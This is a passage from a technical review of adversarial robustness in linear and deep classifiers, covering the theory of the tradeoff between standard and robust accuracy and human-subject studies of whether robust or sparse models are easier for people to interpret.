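Robust training shrinks or removes weights that help on unaltered data, so it usually lowers standard accuracy. The drop was about 2 percentage points for adversarial training on MNIST 3s and 7s, but almost 15 in the suppressor example. Part of the drop can be unavoidable, because on some data no classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. The rest comes from having too few training examples or from using a penalty that doesn't suit the attack.

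### One reliable input and many weak ones

The best-known argument that a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Tsipras and colleagues describe a classification problem with two equally common classes, +1 and −1, one reliable input and d weak ones. The reliable input is +1 or −1 and equals the label with probability p. Each weak input is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η in class +1 and −η in class −1, where η is small.

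Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak inputs. The reliable input alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a single weak input gives it 51.2% of the time. But the noise averages out over many inputs, so a classifier that adds up all the weak ones is right 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06, or 2η, can subtract 0.06 from every weak input in class +1, which moves their averages from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak inputs then have the same distribution as those of class −1, and the classifier that adds them up is right only 0.1% of the time.

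Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces a version of this problem. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

(Here δ is a shortfall in accuracy and not the attacker's change.)

The proof turns on examples in which the reliable input points to one class and the weak inputs point to the other. On unaltered data this happens only when the reliable input is wrong, so the classifier should side with the weak inputs. Under attack it happens whenever the reliable input is right, so the classifier should side with that one. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in. Let s be the share of these examples on which it sides with the reliable input. In the remaining examples all the inputs point the same way, and t is the share on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Then

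standard error = (1 − p)s + pt

robust accuracy = ps + (1 − p)t

Because p is at least ½, each term in the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the first. The robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, and the standard error is at most δ.

When p is 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack. Each percentage point of accuracy gained above 95% on unaltered data lowers the maximum accuracy under attack by 19 points.

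The theorem covers classifiers of every kind, but linear ones already come close to its ceiling. In the next table every weak input has a weight of 0.01, and only the weight on the reliable input changes:

| Weight on the reliable input | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (most accurate) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40.7% | 47.5% |
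| 4 | 95.8% | 73.8% | 79.9% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 94.9% |

The classifier in the last row has lost nearly as much accuracy as a fully robust one would, yet it still has 10,001 non-zero weights. Setting the weak ones to zero would leave only one input to read, but would raise robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. A nearly robust classifier can therefore have as many weights to read as a fragile one.

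Training reaches both extremes of this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak inputs are slightly stronger (η at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, a standard support vector machine has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives every weak input a weight of zero, and both accuracies equal p.

### When the conflict disappears

The theorem applies only when the reliable input is sometimes wrong. If p is 1, a classifier that uses only that input is always right, with or without an attack. Even at p = 0.999, the ceiling no longer restricts a classifier that is 99% accurate.

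The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness also requires a large enough attack budget. With a budget of 0.01 in the example, the weak inputs still correlate with the correct label on average after the attack, and the most accurate classifier has a robust accuracy of 99.1%.

The norm used to measure the attack matters just as much. The most accurate classifier is still right 99.9% of the time against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.06.

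More data or a more complex model wouldn't help, because the theorem applies to any classifier, however it was trained. The proof requires only that the attacker can make the weak inputs of one class look like those of the other, so the inputs needn't be normally distributed.

Real data are unlikely to divide so neatly into one reliable input and thousands of equally weak ones, so Tsipras and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for linear classifiers trained to separate MNIST 5s from 7s. The standard classifier got 92% of unaltered test images right, but only 15% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2. They then repeated standard training using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and, beyond a certain point, robustness fell. The tradeoff here is gradual, and someone can choose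 a balance between the two accuracies by leaving pixels out.

### Round classes, rare classes and unequal inputs

To find out how common such conflicts are, we need both accuracies for more general data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give exact formulas for two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. For a linear classifier with no constant,

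standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / s )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / s )

Here s is the standard deviation of the score within a class, ‖w‖* is the dual norm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The classifier is accurate when its average margin is large compared with the spread of its scores.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, the attack is ℓ2, and the inputs are independent and equally variable, so that each class forms a round cloud. With a variance of 1, s is ‖w‖2, which is also the dual norm, and the robust accuracy becomes Φ(w·μ/‖w‖2 − ε). The attack subtracts ε inside Φ whatever the weights are, so the same weights are best with or without an attack. Making the classifier robust to ℓ2 attacks therefore doesn't reduce its accuracy.

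Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that this holds even when the classifier doesn't have to be linear, and that it breaks down when one class is rarer than the other. They illustrate the second result with round classes whose means have length 1, a class +1 that makes up 20% of the examples, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Working through their formulas gives:

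| | Most accurate classifier | Most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for class +1 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Standard accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of class +1 found, no attack | 62% | 35% |

Always answering −1 would be right 80% of the time, so the robust classifier is only slightly better than ignoring the inputs. It loses 2.5 points of standard accuracy overall, but much more on the rare class, +1. If that class were a disease, the robust classifier would miss almost two-thirds of the patients even with no attacker present.

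The two classifiers in the table have weights in exactly the same proportions and differ only in the threshold, so a person reading the weights would see no difference between them. In this example, robustness lowers accuracy without making the classifier easier to read.

With ℓ∞ attacks, the conflict can arise even when the classes are round and equally common. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best robust weights then come from moving each entry of μ towards zero by ε and stopping at zero. We can apply this to the example with 101 inputs, where the strong input averages 1 and each of the hundred weak ones averages 0.2, by giving every input a standard deviation of 1:

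| ℓ∞ budget | Best robust weights, strong and weak | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 98.4% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 and 0.05 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.19 | 0.81 and 0.01 | 89.2% | 79.3% | 67.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 28.0% |

Robustness barely lowers standard accuracy at first. At a budget of 0.1, the robust classifier loses 0.3 points of standard accuracy, though it gains only 0.8 points under attack. The loss grows steeply just before the budget reaches 0.2, where the classifier stops using the weak inputs, because together those inputs carry most of the information.

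Not every ℓ∞ attack creates this conflict. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) considers inputs that are all equally informative and have equal averages. The attack moves each average towards zero by the same amount, so they stay equal. With unlimited data, the standard and robust classifiers therefore both reach the lowest possible error, as long as the attack budget is smaller than the averages.

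Accuracy and robustness can also conflict under ℓ2 attacks when variation within the classes is unequal. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves that for some pairs of normally distributed classes, the most accurate classifier is almost always right on unaltered data but wrong at least half the time under attack. The tilted boundaries described earlier have the same weakness.

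### Too few examples

All of these results assume that training finds the best weights. With limited data it doesn't, and adversarial training can then raise or lower standard accuracy for reasons unrelated to any conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyse this for round classes, in the limit where the numbers of examples and inputs both grow and their ratio stays fixed. Simulations with 400 inputs matched their predictions almost perfectly. The outcome depends on whether some linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training example, which becomes less likely as examples are added:

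| | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples, and some classifier withstands every attack | No effect on standard accuracy | Lowers it |
| More examples, and no classifier does | Raises it | Raises it, then lowers it as the budget grows |

When the examples are separable, gradient descent settles on the boundary whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. An ℓ2 attack brings every example closer to any boundary by the same distance ε, so robust training has no effect on which boundary gradient descent settles on, and the weights keep their proportions. Training an ℓ2-robust classifier by plain gradient descent on a few hundred images with thousands of pixels each may therefore give the same picture of the weights as standard training.

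The second row improves because a larger ℓ2 budget turns the weights towards the difference between the class means, which is the most accurate direction for round classes. Adversarial training then keeps the classifier from fitting noise, as other forms of regularisation do. Training against ℓ∞ attacks has the same benefit, although the loss of weak but useful inputs eventually outweighs it.

Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in deep networks. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. This suggests using training set size to tell the two causes of lost accuracy apart. If the accuracy gap closes as the training set grows, the classifier was short of data, but if it remains or widens, standard accuracy and robustness probably conflict.

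### A penalty that doesn't suit the attack

When data is scarce, an extra penalty on the weights can matter more than the attack used in training. Vilucchio and colleagues explain why by dividing the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right until the attacker changes them.

In ℓ∞ adversarial training on a small number of examples, the advantage of the ℓ1 penalty over the other penalties came from the boundary error. That error disappeared with the ℓ1 penalty, but not with the others, as the number of examples per input approached zero. For independent inputs with a variance of 1, the attacker's reach relative to a typical score is ε‖w‖1/‖w‖2. This is ε if only one weight is nonzero and 28ε if all 784 pixel weights have equal size. A sparse classifier therefore leaves fewer examples within the attacker's reach,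 even if it uses the wrong inputs.

That last point limits what we can conclude from a low boundary error. With almost no data, any classifier is close to guessing, so it means little that an attack rarely changes its predictions. A sparse list of weights learned from a small sample may therefore look robust while capturing few real patterns.

The attacker may also change inputs more in some directions than in others. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) analyses attacks of this kind, but only with a ridge penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues extended the analysis to other penalties and found the lowest robust error when the penalty was heaviest on the directions in which the attacker could change inputs most. A penalty that doesn't match the attack adds error that seems to come from making the classifier robust.

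### How strong should the penalty be?

Designers usually set the strength of a penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, tested whether that value is also good for robustness. They trained logistic regressions with ridge penalties from 0 to 1 on MNIST 3s and 7s, rescaled to sizes between 10 by 10 and 36 by 36 pixels. At every size, the average distance from the examples to the boundary was largest with the strongest penalties, but accuracy tended to fall as the penalty grew, so a penalty chosen for accuracy gave poor robustness.

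The length of training had a similar effect. Accuracy levelled off early, but the distance to the boundary kept improving for much longer, so stopping once accuracy is steady gives a less robust classifier than further training would. Megyeri and colleagues relate this to geometry. With n inputs, a boundary with random weights of +1 and −1 is on average no more than about 1 away from the point whose inputs all equal 1, however large n is. The best boundary through the origin is √n away from that point. Training starts from something like the random boundary, so the distance has to increase a lot to approach the best possible.

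They ran the same tests on two round, equally common, normally distributed classes, and the best distance and the best accuracy occurred together at almost every penalty, as we would expect from Dobriban and colleagues' theorem. The conflict between the two on the digits therefore comes from the images, not the ridge penalty.

Average distance to the boundary is an imperfect measure of robustness because it can be large while many examples still lie close to the boundary. Tanay and Griffin also found that the strongest penalties can produce a classifier with a large average distance and very high error. The results show that robustness requires a stronger penalty than accuracy does, but they don't show how accurate the classifier would be under attack at each penalty.

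### Attacks that leave the true odds alone

So far, we have counted every successful attack as a failure of the classifier. But if an attacker changes a 3 until it really is an 8, the classifier should change its answer. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate the two cases by calling an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's decision without changing the true score, which determines the real odds of each class.

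Suppose the true score is also linear, with weights w*. A consistent attack then has to be at right angles to w*, or it would change the true score. For an ℓ2 budget, such an attack can reverse the decision on x if and only if

ε × ‖w⊥‖2 ≥ |w·x|

where w⊥ is the part of the classifier's weight vector at right angles to w*. A classifier whose weights point exactly along w* has no such part, so no consistent attack can fool it, however large the budget. The condition for other norms is similar, with the dual norm in place of the length.

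In the suppressor example, the most accurate weights, in the ratio 1 : −0.90, are the true ones, so every attack that reverses the standard classifier's decision also changes the real odds. The readable weights (1, 0) aren't the true ones, and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.62, where both classifiers have a robust accuracy of 64.8%, a consistent attack can reverse the readable classifier's decision on about 20% of examples. By this standard, making the weights easier to read has introduced a weakness that the original classifier didn't have.

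Whether this is the right standard depends on what the attacker is doing. If the inputs fully describe the object, a change in the odds is real, and the classifier should respond to it. A spammer who adds harmless words also changes the odds, since most emails with those words are legitimate, but the email is still spam. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro therefore treat their measure as a lower limit on a classifier's vulnerability to attacks that preserve the true class, and the usual robust error as an upper limit. The accuracy lost to robust training is easier to justify for a spam filter than for a classifier of measurements that nobody has falsified.

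Their condition also suggests two ways to reduce the danger. One is to bring the weights closer to the true ones, which usually takes more data. The other is to penalise the dual norm of the weights, which is an upper bound on the length of w⊥ (or its equivalent in another norm).

### Why richer classifiers can escape the cost

The most recent theoretical result is more favorable to robustness, but it applies only to classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the most accurate boundary possible with the most robust one. They prove that within any bounded region the two stay close when the budget ε is small. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, the gap is at most a constant times ε. If it has corners, the gap is at most a constant times √ε, so cutting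 the budget to a quarter only halves the limit.

These limits apply to a distance, so they don't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy. A small shift of the boundary through a crowded region can misclassify more examples than a larger shift through an empty one. The guarantee for finite training sets also requires a number of examples that grows like 1/ε raised to a power of more than 1.5 times the number of inputs. For 28 by 28 images and a budget ε of 0.1, that is more than 10^1176 examples.

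Both this result and the theorem about one reliable input and many weak ones cover classifiers of any shape. Morris and colleagues describe that theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof never uses linearity. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Morris and colleagues require inputs that vary continuously, while the theorem's reliable input takes only two values. The constant in their result also depends on the data, so it can be large enough to make the limit useless at the budgets that matter.

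For linear classifiers, the guarantee fails for a more basic reason. The most robust boundary may be curved or broken, and a linear classifier can't draw it. Morris and colleagues cite a result by Nakkiran, who found a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive number γ. If γ were ½, a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity and not necessarily with accuracy.

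The earlier example of a black stroke in one of four rows makes this concrete. Here are three rules for telling the images with a stroke from the blank ones, against the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and with every pixel kept between blank and full ink:

| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: add up the ink in all four rows | 100% | 50% |
| Linear: add up the ink in two of the rows | 75% | 75% |
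| Check whether any row is more than half black | 100% | 100% |

No linear classifier can do better than 75% under attack, and one that gets every unaltered image right can't do better than 50%. The third rule avoids these limits because faint grey in four rows never counts as one dark row. It isn't linear, since it looks at each row separately before deciding, but it is easy to explain to a person, perhaps easier than either linear rule. In this case, robustness reduces accuracy only because the classifier has to use a single list of weights.

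### Comparing weights at the same accuracy

The penalty that makes a linear classifier's weights easiest to read generally differs from the one that makes it most accurate. In the example with 101 inputs, a budget of 0.1 keeps 98.4% standard accuracy but leaves all 101 weights on the list. The list shrinks to one input only at a budget of 0.2, where standard accuracy has fallen to 84.1%. Karpathy's smoothest photograph templates also came from the least accurate of three classifiers. But in some cases, such as round classes under ℓ2 attacks, a stronger penalty can improve both the picture of the weights and the accuracy.

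A study that finds robust weights more readable may therefore be comparing a less accurate classifier with a more accurate one. An ordinary penalty that lowered accuracy by the same amount might have made the weights just as readable. The fairest comparison sets the strength of each method so that the classifiers have the same standard accuracy, then reports their robust accuracy for a stated norm and budget. If accuracy can't be matched, plotting readability against accuracy over a range of settings serves the same purpose, as Chalasani and colleagues did for the Gini index of attributions.

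Accuracy also affects experiments in which people predict a classifier's output. If the classifier is accurate, participants can do well just by reading the digit. If the robust classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered images, people may predict its output less well even though its weights are clearer. An experimenter who doesn't report both classifiers' accuracies could mistake this for evidence against robust training.

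## What have experiments with people found?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people compared a robust linear classifier with a standard one trained on the same data, or tried to predict what each would do, so the evidence from people is indirect. The most relevant experiments showed people the weights of linear models but didn't vary the models' robustness. Others tested the linear last layer of a deep network, and the least relevant compared whole deep networks.

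### Apartment prices from two inputs or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw details of apartments on New York's Upper West Side and the price a linear regression predicted for each. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Only some participants saw the model's weights.

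People can work out the two-input model's predictions by hand. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so its prediction for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet is $840,000. The eight-input model had the same weights on bathrooms and floor area. For nearly all the apartments in the experiments, the two models made the same prediction once rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences in what people did therefore came from how the model was presented. It would be hard to isolate the effect of presentation this way when comparing robust and standard classifiers, because the two kinds of training produce different decisions as well as different weights.

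In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the real price. Participants who saw two of the model's weights guessed its predictions best, and those who saw eight guessed worst, behind even those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned to compare eight weights with none, but the second experiment gave the same result.

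So even eight weights on familiar, named inputs were too many to help people predict the model. If ℓ∞ adversarial training removed half of a Spambase filter's 57 inputs, the filter might be no easier to predict.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it counts bathrooms without checking them against bedrooms. With one bathroom the same apartment would have come to about $0.8 million. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't:

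| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants read a warning about the unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

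Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since the harm disappeared when a message in red pointed out the combination. They also suspect that in the first two experiments people stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction. Someone who could predict the model well would have started from a figure that was too high.

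Yet the researchers found the flaw by reading the weights. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom would produce absurd prices for small apartments with many bathrooms, and designed the test cases to expose this. So the weights were useful to experts looking for weaknesses, even though they hindered lay people estimating a series of prices.

Seeing two weights also didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where copying its predictions would have been more accurate than adjusting them. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-input model with visible weights than in the eight-input model with hidden weights (a difference of 0.25 on a five-point scale), but their estimates were no closer to its predictions. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

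The eight-input model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to correct for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have taken this for an error, and the negative weight on obesity in the heart-disease model poses the same difficulty. The researchers also rounded the weights, changing each by no more than a quarter of its standard error. A weight of $350,000 is much easier to use than one of $347,812 (an invented figure). Rounding has nothing to do with robustness, so a fair comparison of robust and standard classifiers would round both sets of weights.

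### Sparse linear layers on a robust network

A deep image classifier usually ends in a linear one. The earlier layers convert the photograph into a list of numbers, called deep features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether people can predict a network's output better when this last layer is sparse, meaning that it uses few features for each class. Their network sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and its original, dense last layer used all 2,048 deep features for every class. They refitted the layer with an elastic-net penalty, which left an average of 39 features per class.

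Participants saw five of the features that the layer used for a class, without being told which class it was. The features were drawn at random from those with substantial weights. Each appeared as a computer-generated picture that activated it strongly, with its weight beside it on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants then chose which of three photographs best matched the five pictures. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the hidden class, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Each layer had 1,000 tasks. Up to five people did each task, and Wong and colleagues took the majority answer, weighted by how confident people were.

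| | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Correct photograph belonged to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Correct photograph belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

The last row is especially useful because people could not succeed in those tasks by naming the object and had to predict the network's output. The photograph the network scored highest for the class didn't show that class, but people given the sparse layer still chose it more than half the time.

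Both layers used the features of the same adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't compare robust with standard training. Wong and colleagues illustrated their results with robust networks because pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to make out. They had to add penalties against fine patterns to draw the standard network's features at all clearly, but not to draw the robust network's. Anyone comparing the two networks with such pictures would have to separate the effect of the drawing method from the clarity of the features themselves.

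The dense layer was also at a disadvantage that had little to do with how clear its features were. Five features are a fair sample of 39 but a tiny part of 2,048. Wong and colleagues measured how much of a layer's accuracy survives when it may use only its ten largest weights for each class, and they did this for both a standard and a robust network:

| Network | Last layer | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with ten per class |
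|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% |

With either layer, ten features summarised the robust network much less well than the standard one. A robust network may therefore have features that people recognise more easily but need more of them for each decision. The first effect would help people in the simulation task and the second would hinder them, but nobody has run that task on the standard network to find out which is stronger.

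Wong and colleagues also studied the mistakes of the robust network with the sparse layer. In 26% of the photographs it misclassified, setting one feature to zero would have corrected the answer. The researchers showed people 1,330 of these photographs without labels. People judged that the feature behind the mistake was present 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a feature picked at random. Again, there was no standard network for comparison.

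The most convincing case of people learning something from a sparse layer involved text, and the people interpreting it were the researchers themselves. Developers had retrained a language model to stop it treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of a toxic comment. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer and saw that identity words now counted heavily as signs that a comment was harmless. To check this, they added the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly classified as toxic. This changed the classification to non-toxic for 74% of them with the sparse layer and 62% with the original dense layer, so the sparse layer had exposed a real flaw in the original model. The method used a penalty on the weights and no adversarial training.

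### What people think of robust saliency maps

Researchers have directly compared robust and standard training for deep networks as a whole, but mostly by their own impressions. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) judged saliency maps by how coherent they looked. It did not use the usual numerical tests because they alter the input, which makes less sense for a network trained to resist alterations. In *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) explain why robust gradients look recognisable, but their evidence is also qualitative. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes that much research already relied on robust networks being easier to understand when this was still unconfirmed.

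Bhusal and colleagues, who had 65 graduate students rate saliency maps, compared three versions of each network, with standard training, with ℓ∞ adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a block that blurs feature maps early in the network. No version combined blurring with standard training. The next table gives each version's accuracy on unaltered images, the Gini index of its saliency maps, and the instability score that compares changes in the map with changes in the output (lower is better). ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

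| Data | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
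| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets but barely changed their sparsity on the third, where the attack budget was also far smaller. It worsened the instability score on all three. Blurring partly reversed this and left sparsity almost unchanged.

The students saw maps for ten images each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced them. The table gives their average agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their choices between the three maps:

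| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

People clearly preferred the robust networks' maps to the standard ones, which is the best available evidence that robust training makes explanations look better to people who didn't build the model. But the average rating of 2.99 is in the middle of the scale, meaning that on average the students neither agreed nor disagreed that the adversarial maps were enough to understand a decision.

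The students' preferences also didn't match the computed scores. On the two datasets they saw, the adversarial and blurred maps differed by only 0.01 on the Gini index, but twice as many students chose the blurred ones. In their comments, students often called the standard maps too noisy and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete", because parts of the object were missing. They may have found the adversarial maps too sparse.

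The students trusted the adversarially trained networks more, by about a point on the scale, although those networks were roughly ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. They were also considerably more satisfied with the maps from those networks, although these reflected what the network used about as faithfully as the maps from standard networks did. One test of faithfulness removes the pixels that a map ranks as most important and measures how far accuracy falls. For the kind of map the students saw, the score was 0.22 with standard training and 0.21 with adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.20 and 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

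### Images on which robust networks disagree

A person can like a network's saliency maps and still disagree with its label for a picture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such disagreements by searching for images that two robust classifiers labeled differently with high confidence. They used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

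Searching over individual pixels tends to produce patterns that people can't recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator trained on photographs, which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. They adjusted those numbers until two classifiers disagreed, with one labelling the picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such images using six pairs of classifiers and eight kinds of object. Sixty participants each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classifiers' labels, and every image received ten judgements.

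On the images built to set it against another classifier, each of the four matched people's choices about half the time:

| Classifier | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the images weren't simply too odd to classify. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

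For each image, people had to choose between two classifiers' answers, so the four classifiers' scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose. Only the split of wins among the classifiers could vary. A classifier with the same category boundaries as people would have beaten all its rivals, and Reznik and colleagues confirmed by simulation that it would have scored about 86%. None of the four came close, so none has the same boundaries as people, but the 50% figure doesn't measure how far their boundaries are from people's.

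A better measure uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is real but much smaller. It may also overstate the difference on everyday photographs, because two robust classifiers had disagreed about every image used. The more robust of the 17 classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

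Reznik and colleagues didn't test any standard classifiers, so their results show that robust networks differ from people, but not that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people. They describe an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) that compared robust networks with standard ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the robust network. When that study compared robust networks with each other, the images were often unrecognisable.

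### A comparison of 144 vision models

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked the reverse question, whether models that resemble people are more robust. They used the scores of 144 vision models on 105 existing benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's choices or mistakes with people's, some compare its internal activity with brain recordings, and others measure how well it performs tasks such as recognising distorted images. Researchers call this resemblance alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment score that compares a saliency map with an image. They then attacked every model with ℓ∞ changes of three sizes, up to 1/255 per pixel.

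A model's average resemblance to people's behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy against the weakest attack, and almost none against the two stronger ones. Average resemblance to brain activity explained slightly more, at 9% for the weakest attack and 3% for the strongest. Individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Models that relied on an object's shape when shape and texture conflicted tended to be more robust, as did models whose responses to textures were more like the visual system's. But on many of the behavioural benchmarks, more human-like models were less robust against the stronger attacks.

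The study recruited no new participants. Its models differed in design and training data as well as in whether they were trained adversarially, so it can't show what adversarial training does to a particular model. It suggests that models can resemble people in several separate ways, only some of which are associated with robustness. This may help explain why one experiment finds robust networks more human-like and another finds them far from human.

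### Clearer pictures, different boundaries

The students' preference for robust saliency maps is compatible with the disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found. A deep network's saliency map describes how the score responds to small changes around one image, and adversarial training acts on those responses near the training photographs. It doesn't directly constrain the network on images further away, where Reznik and colleagues looked, so the boundary there can fall almost anywhere. The results from Feather and colleagues' listeners fit the same explanation, since robust speech networks produced sounds that were more recognisable but still far from perfect.

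The first half of this explanation doesn't hold for a linear classifier, because a single picture of the weights and the constant determine the whole boundary, both near the data and far from it.

People could still recognise the picture but draw the boundary in a different place from the classifier. For example, a classifier of 3s and 7s might have weights exactly equal to the class-mean difference, which makes its picture as recognisable as ℓ2 training can. If the weighted sum of the pixels is 12 for a typical 3 and 4 for a typical 7, a constant of −8 puts the boundary halfway between them. Printing the 3 with half as much ink lowers its weighted sum to 6 and its score to −2, so the classifier calls it a 7, which no person would do. A reader could work out this mistake from the weights and the constant, but would be unlikely to guess it from seeing a 3 in the picture.

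### What carries over to linear classifiers

The apartment experiments are the most relevant here, because they showed people the weights of a linear model. They suggest that a very short list of weights helps people predict the model's output and that a moderately long one may not. ℓ∞ adversarial training can shorten the list that much, but so can an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. ℓ1 adversarial training spreads the weights evenly over many inputs, which should make prediction harder. Nobody has tested this on a classifier, and people can often predict a classifier's output without using its weights.

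Wong and colleagues' results apply partly to this question. The last layers they studied were linear classifiers, and sparsity greatly improved people's predictions. But the inputs to those layers were features that a deep network had learned, each with its own picture. A single pixel has no such picture, so a participant would learn almost nothing from seeing five pixels used by an MNIST classifier.

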